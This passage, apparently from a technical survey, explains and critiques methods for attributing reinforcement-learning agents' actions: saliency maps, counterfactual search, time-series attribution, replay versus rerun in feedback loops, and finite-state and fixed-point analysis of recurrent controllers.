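Suppose a car brakes whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and at this moment there are both. If red lights occur in half of all states and pedestrians independently in a tenth, the car brakes in 55 per cent of states. Either feature alone raises this to 100 per cent, so each gets credit for half of the increase, 22.5 percentage points. If the same car moves to a city where 90 per cent of states have a red light, it already brakes in 91 per cent of states, and each credit falls to 4.5 points, although the policy and what the car sees at this moment are the same. The credits depend on how often the car meets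 each state, and in a feedback loop this partly depends on the car's own actions.

Software for computing Shapley values adds its own approximations. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and then calculates Shapley values for the trees. The result explains the trees, and it applies to the policy only as far as the trees and the policy agree.

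### Inputs the environment could never produce

Perturbation methods rely on the network's response to an altered image. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a plain grey square adds new information, such as edges. In their example, the grey square makes a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. Blurring adds less information, but it still creates images that an Atari game never produces, such as one with a blurred ball.

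In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain the problem with a causal diagram. The game has an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. The console turns this state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into action scores. A mask or blur changes the pixels without changing the game state, so it may create an image that no game state could produce. The network learned from images of real play, and its training did not determine what it should return for other images.

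Atrey and colleagues call such a change a distortion. They contrast it with changes to the game state that preserve the concept of interest, such as reflecting the whole wall of bricks, and with "fat-hand" changes that accidentally alter other relevant things. Masking a ball in only one of four stacked frames is also unrealistic, because it makes the ball vanish for an instant. Shapley credits can depend on impossible inputs too, as in the crosswind example. *Why the Agent Made that Decision (2024)* criticises perturbation methods as unfaithful and instead learns a mask that keeps the policy's output close to the original. But it still judges a mask by how the policy responds to masked inputs.

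### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey and colleagues also examined how researchers use saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a set of 90. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims, or 7 per cent, came with further experiments. Some of the claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

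They then tested three such explanations, using agents without memory and a version of the games that let them edit the game state. The console drew each edited state as usual, so the network received only legitimate images.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means that the agent aims at tunnels, in which case the highlight should move with the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The agent may have learned something about tunnels where it usually digs them, but the general claim that it aims at tunnels does not hold.

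The second game was Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps per condition, all four changes reduced the reward by differing amounts, mostly because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score barely changed.

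They also calculated how closely the change in reward followed the change in saliency.

| Saliency method | Correlation across the four alterations |
|---|---|
| Object | 0.041 to 0.274 |
| Blur | −0.10 to −0.02 |
| Jacobian | 0.26 to 0.29 |

The main text says that all but one of the object-saliency correlations were insignificant, but the appendix gives significant p-values for three of the four. These correlations are still weak, and may be partly due to the method, which set saliency to 0 after an agent died.

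The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how it did so or what would happen if the score changed. Even a perfect map might have correlated poorly with reward here, because the map concerns one action and the reward depends on hundreds of actions and the maze's response to them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against inferring behaviour from the maps, as 40 of the 46 claims did, than against the maps themselves.

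The third explanation was that the agent avoids enemies by watching the nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a significant correlation between distance and object saliency, in opposite directions (0.119 and −0.275). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, they found no effect on saliency. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

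### Later benchmarks

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They first randomised the agents' networks layer by layer, starting with the output layer, to see whether the maps changed. The maps from Greydanus's method changed little when the output layer was random, even though this layer affects the decision most directly. When they changed the formula to measure only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

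The other test starts with a fully obscured image and uncovers the most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. SARFA did best at finding what mattered to the choice of action, and simple occlusion with black patches did best for the estimated value of the situation. Both results held only when the test obscured the image with black. When it used random noise, random maps scored slightly higher than every method on the choice of action in two of the four games. Changing the perturbation used to make the maps improved the scores on noise but lowered those on black to about the level of random maps, so no method did well in every version of the test.

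This test has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates, since a half-uncovered image is no more realistic than a masked one. Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, which extends the comparison to games with numerical inputs, also measures fidelity partly by replacing features with padding values such as zero. In Lunar Lander, one of its games, a horizontal position of zero means that the craft is directly above the landing pad, not that its position is unknown.

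Researchers have since used the maps more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows an agent's saliency throughout training instead of interpreting a few frames. But researchers still have no complex agent whose reasons are known in advance, against which they could check the maps. Maier and colleagues note that surveys repeatedly list this kind of evaluation as an open need. They have rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can pass and which matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. This provides a known mechanism for the console but not for an agent that plays on it, and so far they have demonstrated the program only with a qualitative study of gradients.

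### Searching for the smallest change

Describing the state with a few meaningful variables avoids unrealistic pixels. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for deterministic policies in environments with discrete states. In its main example, a taxi in a 5 by 5 grid collects and delivers a passenger. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (four landmarks or the taxi) and the destination, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

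They define the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in numerical variables, plus 1 for every categorical variable that differs. States at distance 1 are neighbours. An explanation of the action in state s then has two parts:

- The robustness region is the set of states that one can reach from s by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the action ever changing.
- The minimal counterfactuals are the states closest to s in which the policy acts differently.

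A breadth-first search finds both. It queries the policy at s, then at the neighbours of s, then at their neighbours, and continues outwards only from states where the policy chooses the original action. It cannot miss the nearest counterfactual, because every state closer to s has the original action, so the search continues through it. Unlike a saliency score, the result is exact, because the search does not approximate the policy.

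When the trained taxi picked up a passenger at the passenger's landmark, the region contained only 3 states, which differed in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell changed the action. When the taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states. In a second environment, an empty room with a goal, Elashkin and Grumberg found one forward move with a region of 16 states and another with a region of 2. They called the second move brittle.

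The size of a region needs interpretation. The paper treats a region of 3 states as precision in the taxi and one of 2 states as fragility in the empty room, while an untrained taxi that drove into a wall had a region of 9. An empty room may also have several equally short routes, so a policy that easily switches from moving forward to turning may still reach the goal just as quickly, but one would have to run the policy to find out.

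The search takes more computation as it visits more states. A shorter version stops at the distance of the nearest counterfactual, but this helps only if there are few variables. An 84 by 84 image with only black and white pixels can have exactly three pixels changed in about 58 billion ways. Such a search would also bring back the unrealistic images. The results also depend on the chosen variables, because describing the same states differently changes which of them are neighbours. Even in the taxi environment, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable, so a region may include situations that never occur.

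### Is the map from state to action a complete explanation?

STACHE shows part of the map from states to actions. For the taxi, the whole map could be printed as a table with 500 rows, and it is unclear whether that would leave anything to explain.

There is a good argument that the history of the run would add nothing to the explanation. A system is *Markov* if its next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance. If the policy observes this state fully and has no memory, the past can affect its action only through the present state. The table gives the action for that state and for every other state. Anyone who knew the table and the state could predict the action, and knowing the history of the run would not improve the prediction.

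The table may be too long to read, but it correctly and completely describes how the controller responds. It does not explain why those states arise, as the crosswind car without memory shows. The car's policy is u(t) = −0.5 y(t), and the wind is 1. Suppose three cars have this policy but respond to steering with different strengths P, so that y(t) = P u(t−1) + 1.

| Response to steering P | Offsets in steps 1 to 5 | Later |
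|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 | settles at two thirds |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | swings between 0 and 1 for ever |
| 3 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, 3.4375 | swings further and further off the road |

In all three cars, the complete explanation of each single action is that the correction is minus half the offset. This explains why the third car steers at −0.875 in step 3, given that it is 1.75 units off centre. It does not explain why the car is so far off centre, because that also depends on how the car responded to earlier corrections. Conversely, two taxi policies that differ only in their actions in the unreachable states have different tables but always behave identically.

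The claim that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels is also about a sequence of events, in which the agent moves the paddle, the ball bounces and a gap in the wall grows. Even a complete table would not be enough to determine whether the claim is true without the rules of the game.

The argument also requires the policy to observe the full state, which is rare outside games and simulations. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A stack of frames also shows its direction. In driving, however, if a pedestrian has walked behind a parked van, the last four camera images may not show them. A policy that still slows down for that pedestrian must be using something it observed earlier.

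## Tracing an action back to earlier observations

In step 10, the crosswind car's current reading accounts for only about a thousandth of its correction of −0.999. The rest comes from earlier readings, which the policy's memory adds up:

u(10) = −0.5 [ y(1) + y(2) + … + y(10) ]

The first reading contributes −0.5, the second −0.25, the third −0.125 and so on. A large recurrent network does not reduce to a simple sum like this, so researchers edit the input sequence and see how the output changes. They have mostly done this for models that predict from time series, such as a patient's vital signs or a customer's transactions.

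*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains that there is more than one way to apply such edits to a network with memory. One can freeze the hidden state and edit only the current input, but for the crosswind car this would explain only a thousandth of the correction. One can treat the hidden state as a single extra feature, but it would then get nearly all the credit, with no indication of which readings were responsible. Or one can edit the whole sequence, as the methods below do.

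### Methods that attribute over time

TimeSHAP extends Shapley values to sequences. It gives each time step j a switch z(j), which is 1 if the step keeps its real values and 0 if it gets average values from the training data. If h(z) is the edited sequence and f is the network, the method fits

f( h(z) ) ≈ w(0) + w(1) z(1) + … + w(n) z(n)

to the network's outputs for many settings of the switches. It weights the settings so that w(j) approximates the Shapley value of step j. The credits add up to the difference between the real output and the output for an entirely average sequence. Switching features on and off instead of time steps gives credits for features.

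There are 2ⁿ settings for n steps, so TimeSHAP groups older steps together. It works backwards from the latest step and calculates the joint credit of everything older. Once that credit falls below a threshold, all the older steps count as one player. Bento and colleagues tested this on a network that detects bank account takeovers. For the sequences it flagged, they could group all but the most recent 10 per cent of events, and the latest event contributed 41 per cent of the score on average. The credits also pointed to the client's age, and an audit later confirmed that the network raised more false alarms about older clients.

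Grouping saves so much here because old events had little effect on the score. It would save nothing for the crosswind car, whose first reading contributes half the correction.

TimeSHAP explains one final output, but a policy produces an output at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction about an intensive-care patient at every step, and explains each prediction in terms of all the steps up to that point.

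FIT, by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, explains changes in the output. Its score for a set of features S at step t is

I(S, t) = KL( p(y | X to t) ‖ p(y | X to t−1) ) − KL( p(y | X to t) ‖ p(y | X to t−1, S at t) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p is the network's predicted distribution. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when the observations of step t arrived. The second measures how much of that movement would be missing if only the features in S had arrived. A separate generative model fills in plausible values for the other features.

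To apply FIT to the crosswind car, suppose the policy draws its correction from a normal distribution with mean u(t) and standard deviation σ. There is only one feature, so the second term is 0 and the score is [u(t) − u(t−1)]² / (2σ²). Each change in the correction is half the previous one, so the score falls by three quarters at each step and is almost zero by step 10. FIT shows when the important information arrived, but it does not divide the correction of −0.999 among the earlier observations.

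With Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, look for the smallest part of the input that is enough to reproduce the output. Each feature i at each step t gets a mask value m(t, i) between 0 and 1, and the method replaces the reading with

m(t, i) x(t, i) + (1 − m(t, i)) μ(t, i)

where μ is the feature's average over neighbouring steps. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

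[ f(edited X) − f(X) ]² + λ₁ A + λ₂ Σ | m(t+1, i) − m(t, i) |

The penalty A keeps the mask close to one that preserves a chosen fraction of the inputs and hides the rest. The last term discourages abrupt changes over time.

Averaging over neighbours produces plausible values, but it can hide the importance of a steady signal. Once the crosswind car without memory has settled, every reading equals the average of its neighbours, so replacing it changes nothing. A mask of zeros would reproduce the steering perfectly, even though the policy responds only to the offset. In a loop, the later neighbours also reflect the car's response to the reading. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a version that averages only past values.

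The last group of methods builds on integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input X′ to the real input X:

credit(t, i) = ( x(t, i) − x′(t, i) ) ∫₀¹ ∂f( X′ + α(X − X′) ) / ∂x(t, i) dα

This helps where the gradient at the input itself is zero, as for the car that brakes for any obstacle within 10 metres. The credits add up to f(X) − f(X′). For the crosswind car, with a baseline of zero offsets, they are −0.5, −0.25 and so on. These equal its Shapley values because the policy is linear.

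For a nonlinear network the path matters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a well-known chaotic system, warns that a straight path can pass through physically meaningless states even when both ends are realistic. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, therefore keep random stretches of the sequence at their real values and scale only the rest. If M is 1 for the inputs being scaled and 0 for the others, their credit is

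credit(t, i) = average over M of x(t, i) ∫₀¹ ∂f( α M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ X ) / ∂x(t, i) dα

where the average covers only masks that scale the reading in question. The credits no longer have to add up to the change in output.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, take a path γ through the actual past. Their method, SWING, uses an earlier window of the recording as its baseline and passes through the windows in between:

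credit(t, i) = ∫₀¹ [ ∂f( γ(α) ) / ∂x(t, i) ] × [ ∂γ(t, i) / ∂α ] dα

SWING explains a change in output between two times by subtracting the credits for the earlier output from those for the later one. It averages over two baselines so that the results add up to the change. In one example, a patient's estimated risk of sepsis falls from 90 to 70 per cent. An ordinary explanation of the 70 per cent would show why the risk is high, but the doctor wants to know what has improved.

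All these methods attribute an action to readings at particular times, which may not be the most natural unit. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to frequencies and trends. This might suit controllers, since engineers often describe them by how they respond to slow and fast disturbances.

### Benchmarks since 2020

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested gradient, perturbation and Shapley methods on several kinds of network, using synthetic series of 50 features and 50 time steps in which the entries carrying the signal were known. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature in them, and in many cases they did about as well as a random ranking. For a standard recurrent network, removing the highest-ranked inputs did not clearly reduce accuracy more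 than removing random ones.

One way to improve the results is to score the time steps first, then score features only within the important steps, and multiply the two scores. On a task where the signal moved around, this clearly improved the combined precision and recall of plain gradients, from 0.225 to 0.335 on a scale up to 1, but the explanations were still poor.

Later methods did better on their own tests. In a test where only a few of 50 features mattered, Crabbé and van der Schaar measured a recall of 0.58 for Dynamask and 0.14 to 0.16 for the alternatives. In another test, exactly one of three features mattered at each step, so a third of the inputs were important. Dynamask marked 32 per cent of the inputs as important, and integrated gradients marked 87 per cent.

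Results on that second test also depend heavily on how a correct answer is defined. Tonekaboni and colleagues had generated similar data but counted a feature as important only at the moment a hidden state switched. FIT ranked important entries above unimportant ones 80 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the next best method. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant feature as important at every step, and FIT's precision was 0.44, half of Dynamask's 0.88. When Jang and colleagues ran Dynamask on data of this type, its precision was 0.34.

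Nobody knows the correct explanation for real data, so most researchers use deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring inputs from a sequence, much as image tests erase the highest-scoring parts of an image. The resulting drop in the output is usually called comprehensiveness (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Jang and colleagues found that removing many inputs at once can hide their effects, because opposing contributions cancel out. If two readings contribute +0.4 and −0.4, removing both changes nothing, while removing two that contribute +0.1 each changes the output by 0.2, so the test favours the explanation with the weaker pair. Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference, removes inputs one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.8 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

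The choice of measure reversed the ranking of methods on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Cumulative difference | Comprehensiveness (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Extrmask, a later learned mask | 0.204 | 23.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.1 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 |

Jang and colleagues designed both TIMING and the measure on which it performs best. But plain integrated gradients, a method from 2017, scores nearly as well here, so the result doesn't favour only their own method. TIMING's advantage was much larger on boiler data, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578. Researchers haven't settled on one approach, and *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) still describes masks as the dominant one.

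A deletion test also needs a replacement for the deleted reading, and the result depends on which one is used. If we replace the crosswind car's second reading, 0.5, with 0 and leave the other readings alone, the correction in step 10 weakens from −0.999 to −0.749. If we instead repeat the previous reading, as Tonekaboni and colleagues do in their tests, the correction strengthens to −1.249. Kim and colleagues compared replacements on hospital data and scored how unrealistic the edited series were. Zeros scored 0.840, averages 0.222 and repeating the last value 0.093. The measured effect of the deletions was more than twice as large with zeros as with repeated values, so much of the effect with zeros probably came from the unfamiliar input. *GRAIL* (2026) tests each method with both a neutral replacement and a realistic one.

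People also disagree about what counts as an error. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that gradient methods give credit to an input that makes no difference on any realistic data. That credit might still be useful to someone who wants to know how the network would react to an unrealistic input.

An explanation method that does well on average may still explain an individual run poorly. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports deletion tests on 30 series drawn at random from about 175,000. The explanations did significantly better than a random order, but the standard deviation across series was about as large as the average effect.

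### Deleting the first reading

All these tests edit part of a recording and leave the rest unchanged, which can give the wrong answer for a system in a loop. Suppose the crosswind car's sensor had returned 0 in step 1, when the car was 1 unit off centre. There are two ways to work out what the later corrections would have been.

In a *replay*, we give the policy the edited recording, with all later readings unchanged. In a *rerun*, we give the policy a reading of 0 in step 1 and then let it steer the car in the same wind.

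| Step t | Original correction | Replay | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.875 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.9375 | −0.4375 | −0.875 |
| 10 | −0.999 | −0.499 | −0.998 |
| later | tends to −1 | tends to −0.5 | tends to −1 |

Let e(t) be the new correction minus the original one. In both cases, e(1) = 0.5 because the policy doesn't make its first correction of −0.5. The policy then follows u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t) as before.

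In the replay, y(t) is the same as in the original run, so it cancels when we subtract one run from the other:

e(t) = e(t−1) = 0.5

The difference never shrinks. The first reading gets credit for half of the final correction, matching the Shapley values and integrated gradients above.

In the rerun, the car's next offset depends on its last correction, since y(t) = u(t−1) + 1. A difference in the correction therefore causes the same difference in the next reading:

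e(t) = e(t−1) − 0.5 e(t−1) = 0.5 e(t−1)

so e(t) = 0.5^t, which is about 0.001 in step 10 and tends to zero. The car stays off centre for longer, senses this and corrects it. Its later readings are larger than the original ones by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, a total of 1. The policy multiplies this by −0.5 and so makes up exactly the correction it missed.

The replay shows what the policy computed from this record, and half of the correction in step 10 does come from the first reading, through the policy's memory. An engineer who suspects that the memory loses old readings should use a replay. The rerun shows how the first reading affected what happened in the world. An investigator who wants to know whether a sensor fault in step 1 changed the car's steering in step 10 should use a rerun, which would show that the fault made almost no difference.

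More realistic edits don't remove this discrepancy. The edited record in the replay (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) is already realistic, because the car would produce exactly this record if there were no wind in step 1 and a wind of 0.5 from step 2 onwards. The replay's final correction of −0.5 is right for that weaker wind. So a method can give the network only familiar inputs and still not show what would have happened in the original wind.

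### Why deletion tests on recordings favour one answer

We can delete any of the other readings in the same way. The table shows how much each deletion alone changes the correction in step 10.

| Deleted reading | Change in a replay | Change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Step 5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Step 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The rerun column is constant because each reading that reaches the policy halves the distance between the correction and −1, no matter when it arrives. Ten readings leave a distance of 0.5¹⁰ and any nine leave 0.5⁹, a difference of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

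The rerun column adds up to only about 0.01 across all ten readings, although the car would not correct at all without any readings. The readings can replace one another, so deleting one at a time understates their combined effect. Shapley values account for this by considering every combination of readings. If we calculate them from reruns, all ten readings are interchangeable and each gets a tenth of the correction, whereas if we use replays, the first reading gets half.

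The replay credits would score very well in a deletion test on the recording, because removing the first reading halves the output, removing the second takes away another quarter, and so on. Ten equal credits would score no better than a random order, even though they correctly describe how the readings affected the correction in the actual loop. The test can't detect this because it is itself a replay, comparing f(record) with f(edited record). A high score is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the policy's computation, but not evidence of what a reading changed on the road.

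Running the deletion test in a simulator instead would support the equal credits, but this requires a model of the environment and a way to reproduce the same disturbances, neither of which a recording provides.

### When replay and rerun agree

The two procedures agree over short horizons. In the last row of the table, the deleted reading affects only the current action, which hasn't yet had time to change another reading. In a machine that responds slowly, the procedures may agree for many steps.

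They also agree approximately when feedback is weak. Suppose the environment responds to steering with strength P, so that y(t) = P u(t−1) + 1. The same derivation gives

difference in the rerun = 0.5 (1 − 0.5 P)^(t−1)

while the difference in the replay remains 0.5. In step 10, the rerun gives:

| Response to steering P | Difference in the rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 |
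| 1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | −19.2 |

With a response of 0.01, the replay overstates the effect of one missing reading by about 5 per cent. With a response of 5, the car overcorrects more and more, and the replay greatly understates that effect.

When P is 0, the action can't affect the inputs and the agreement is exact. This must hold for all the later inputs that the policy uses, not just the deleted one. For example, a car can't change the reading on its wind gauge, so if it steers only by the gauge, a replay is enough. If it also steers by its measured offset, deleting a gauge reading changes the steering, which changes the later offsets, and the car may correct the error as before.

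The hospital benchmarks meet this condition. Doctors' treatments affected the patients' readings, but the network did not, because researchers trained it later to predict deaths. A replay can therefore show what the network would have predicted from a different record. If a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to treat first, a high predicted risk could lead to treatment that changed the patient's next readings. Deleting an early reading from the record would then still show how the network used that reading, but not what the network would have predicted later without it.

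## Describing the memory of a recurrent controller

The crosswind car's only memory is its previous correction, a single number with an obvious meaning. A recurrent network that plays Atari games may carry 32 numbers from one step to the next, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. Attribution over time can show which earlier observations affected an action through those numbers, but not what information the network stores or for how long. Researchers have tried to make such memories readable by converting them into a short list of discrete states, by studying where the hidden state settles, and by building controllers from a few neurons that people can inspect individually.

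### Turning the memory into a finite-state machine

A *Moore machine* is a controller with a finite number of memory states. Each state has one action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. If the machine is small, a reader can draw it as a diagram and trace what it will do. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts recurrent policies into Moore machines.

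They first run the trained policy and record its hidden states, along with the features it extracts from each image. They then train two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, one for the hidden states and one for the features. The compressed version consists of units that can only be −1, 0 or 1:

b(x) = D( round( E(x) ) )

E compresses and D reconstructs. Inserting the autoencoders into the policy network limits its memory to finitely many values and, if the reconstruction is good, has little effect on its behaviour. If the score drops, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the network to reproduce the original policy's action probabilities. Finally, they run the modified policy, list the states and transitions that occur, and merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm.

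The extraction method was tested on invented tasks for which the smallest correct machine was known. One task needed no memory, one needed only a count of the steps, and one needed both memory and observations. The method found the smallest correct machine in all but one configuration. The exception was on the task that needed both, where the smallest autoencoders gave a machine with 50 states instead of 10. The complexity of an extracted machine can therefore depend on the analyst's settings as well as on the policy.

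They then applied it to six Atari games, with four combinations of autoencoder sizes for each.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before merging | States after merging | Distinct observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
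| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching the policy play. In the Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next state, so the machine needs no memory.

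The Breakout machine describes its policy less faithfully, because it scores at most 423 and the policy scores 773. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to a rare state. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The modified policy plays well until then but doesn't press the button, which ends the run.

Rounding can also stop a memory from serving its purpose. Suppose the crosswind car can remember only multiples of 0.4. Its correction goes from 0 to −0.4 and then to −0.8, at which point the car is 0.2 units off centre. The policy calculates a new correction of −0.9, which rounds back to −0.8, so the car stays 0.2 units off centre forever. No rounding error is larger than 0.1, but the car has lost the integral action that brought it back to the centre.

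### What the states stand for

A machine with three states is easy to draw but may be hard to interpret. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states groups moments of a game that look quite different to a person. The merging algorithm preserves the machine's actions but does not check whether people can make sense of the resulting states.

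They therefore went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawing. For example, they replaced each long chain of states in which there was no choice with a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states in which the next step depends on the observation. One Pong machine had 384 states but only two decision points, and one Bowling machine had 630 states and five decision points.

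In the Pong example, the network had learned separate loops of moves for odd and even rounds, in which the ball starts in very slightly different places. A single decision point selects between these loops once per round, and the two images that led to different choices were almost identical. A saliency map for this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which misleadingly suggests that the policy watches the ball in order to aim.

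To find out whether such choices mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left policies that ignore the screen. They compare the original policies to a driver who responds to the temperature without needing to, choosing between two equally good routes by whether it is an odd or even number.

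According to one analysis, Pong needs no memory, and according to the other, it needs no observations. They can both be right because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same moves always produce the same images, so a policy that has counted its steps already has the information the screen would give it. To tell whether a policy relies on its step count or on the screen, one would have to change the game, for instance by starting the ball in a new position.

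The other tasks that Danesh and colleagues studied had this kind of variation, and there the observations mattered. A policy that balances a pole on a cart kept two decision points, which depend mainly on how fast the pole is falling and on its angle. Danesh and colleagues could not concisely summarise a policy that lands a spacecraft, which kept 184 or 230 decision points, depending on the size of the autoencoders. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different runs had few states in common and the machines became hard to analyse. They were unsure whether their method was at fault or the policy had stored a large collection of fixed routines.

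Finite-state extraction is still useful when someone needs to check a controller as well as read it. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the same method to tasks with formal requirements on the order of events.

### Fixed points and time constants

Many memories hold quantities that vary smoothly, such as a speed or a running total, and a list of states suits them badly. Neuroscientists who study recurrent networks instead treat the hidden state as a point that moves. If F is the network's update rule, then

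h(t+1) = F( h(t), input )

A *fixed point* h* is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged. To find such points, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) sets the input to zero and searches for hidden states that minimise

q(h) = (1/N) ‖ h − F(h, 0) ‖²

where N is the number of units. The search starts from many hidden states that the network visited while working, so that it finds points relevant to the task. Points where the state moves very slowly are often good enough. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the motion:

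h(t+1) − h* ≈ J [ h(t) − h* ]

J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. If an eigenvalue λ has a magnitude below 1, deviations in its direction decay with a time constant of −1/ln|λ| steps, which is about 9.5 steps for 0.9 and about 100 steps for 0.99. If the magnitude is above 1, deviations grow. If λ is close to 1, deviations change little at each step, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) describes such slow directions as the ones that can add up inputs and retain the total.

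*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman-Grobman theorem to justify the approximation. The theorem covers only fixed points where no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. A perfect memory has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover it.

### The crosswind controller alone and in its loop

With an input of zero, the crosswind car's policy becomes

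u(t) = u(t−1)

Every value is a fixed point, so the eigenvalue is 1 and the time constant is infinite. The analysis is correct, and it describes the policy as a device that stores a number indefinitely.

Now we connect the car. Its offset is y(t) = P u(t−1) + 1, where P is its response to steering, so

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 [ P u(t−1) + 1 ] = (1 − 0.5 P) u(t−1) − 0.5

The eigenvalue of the coupled system is 1 − 0.5 P. For the original car, P = 1 and the eigenvalue is 0.5, so any deviation of the correction from its only fixed point, −1, halves at every step. The time constant is about 1.4 steps.

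| Response to steering P | Eigenvalue of the policy alone | Eigenvalue of the loop | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | returns slowly to the middle |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | halves its offset at every step |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | overshoots, then settles |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | swings further and further off the road |

Someone who analysed only the network would describe all four cars the same way. The two eigenvalues also explain why the effect of a missing first reading never faded in a replay but halved at every step in a rerun.

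Setting a different constant input does not solve the problem. If the policy receives a constant offset of 0.1, its correction changes by −0.05 at every step, so there is no fixed point. In the real loop, the correction would reduce the offset. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) analyzes an agent that never stands still, which raises a related difficulty. The network receives its own last action as an input, so to let the hidden state settle, the paper uses the average of all four possible moves, an input that never occurs in practice.

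### Cycles in the joint system

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses much larger policies together with their environments. The agents solve the same maze or video-game level repeatedly. After each attempt the environment resets but the hidden state does not, so an agent can remember what it has learned.

Once an agent has found a good route, its hidden state traces the same closed curve on every attempt. Li and colleagues identify these curves as *limit cycles*, orbits to which the system returns after a small disturbance. To check, they run two copies of agent and environment with a tiny difference δ between them and calculate

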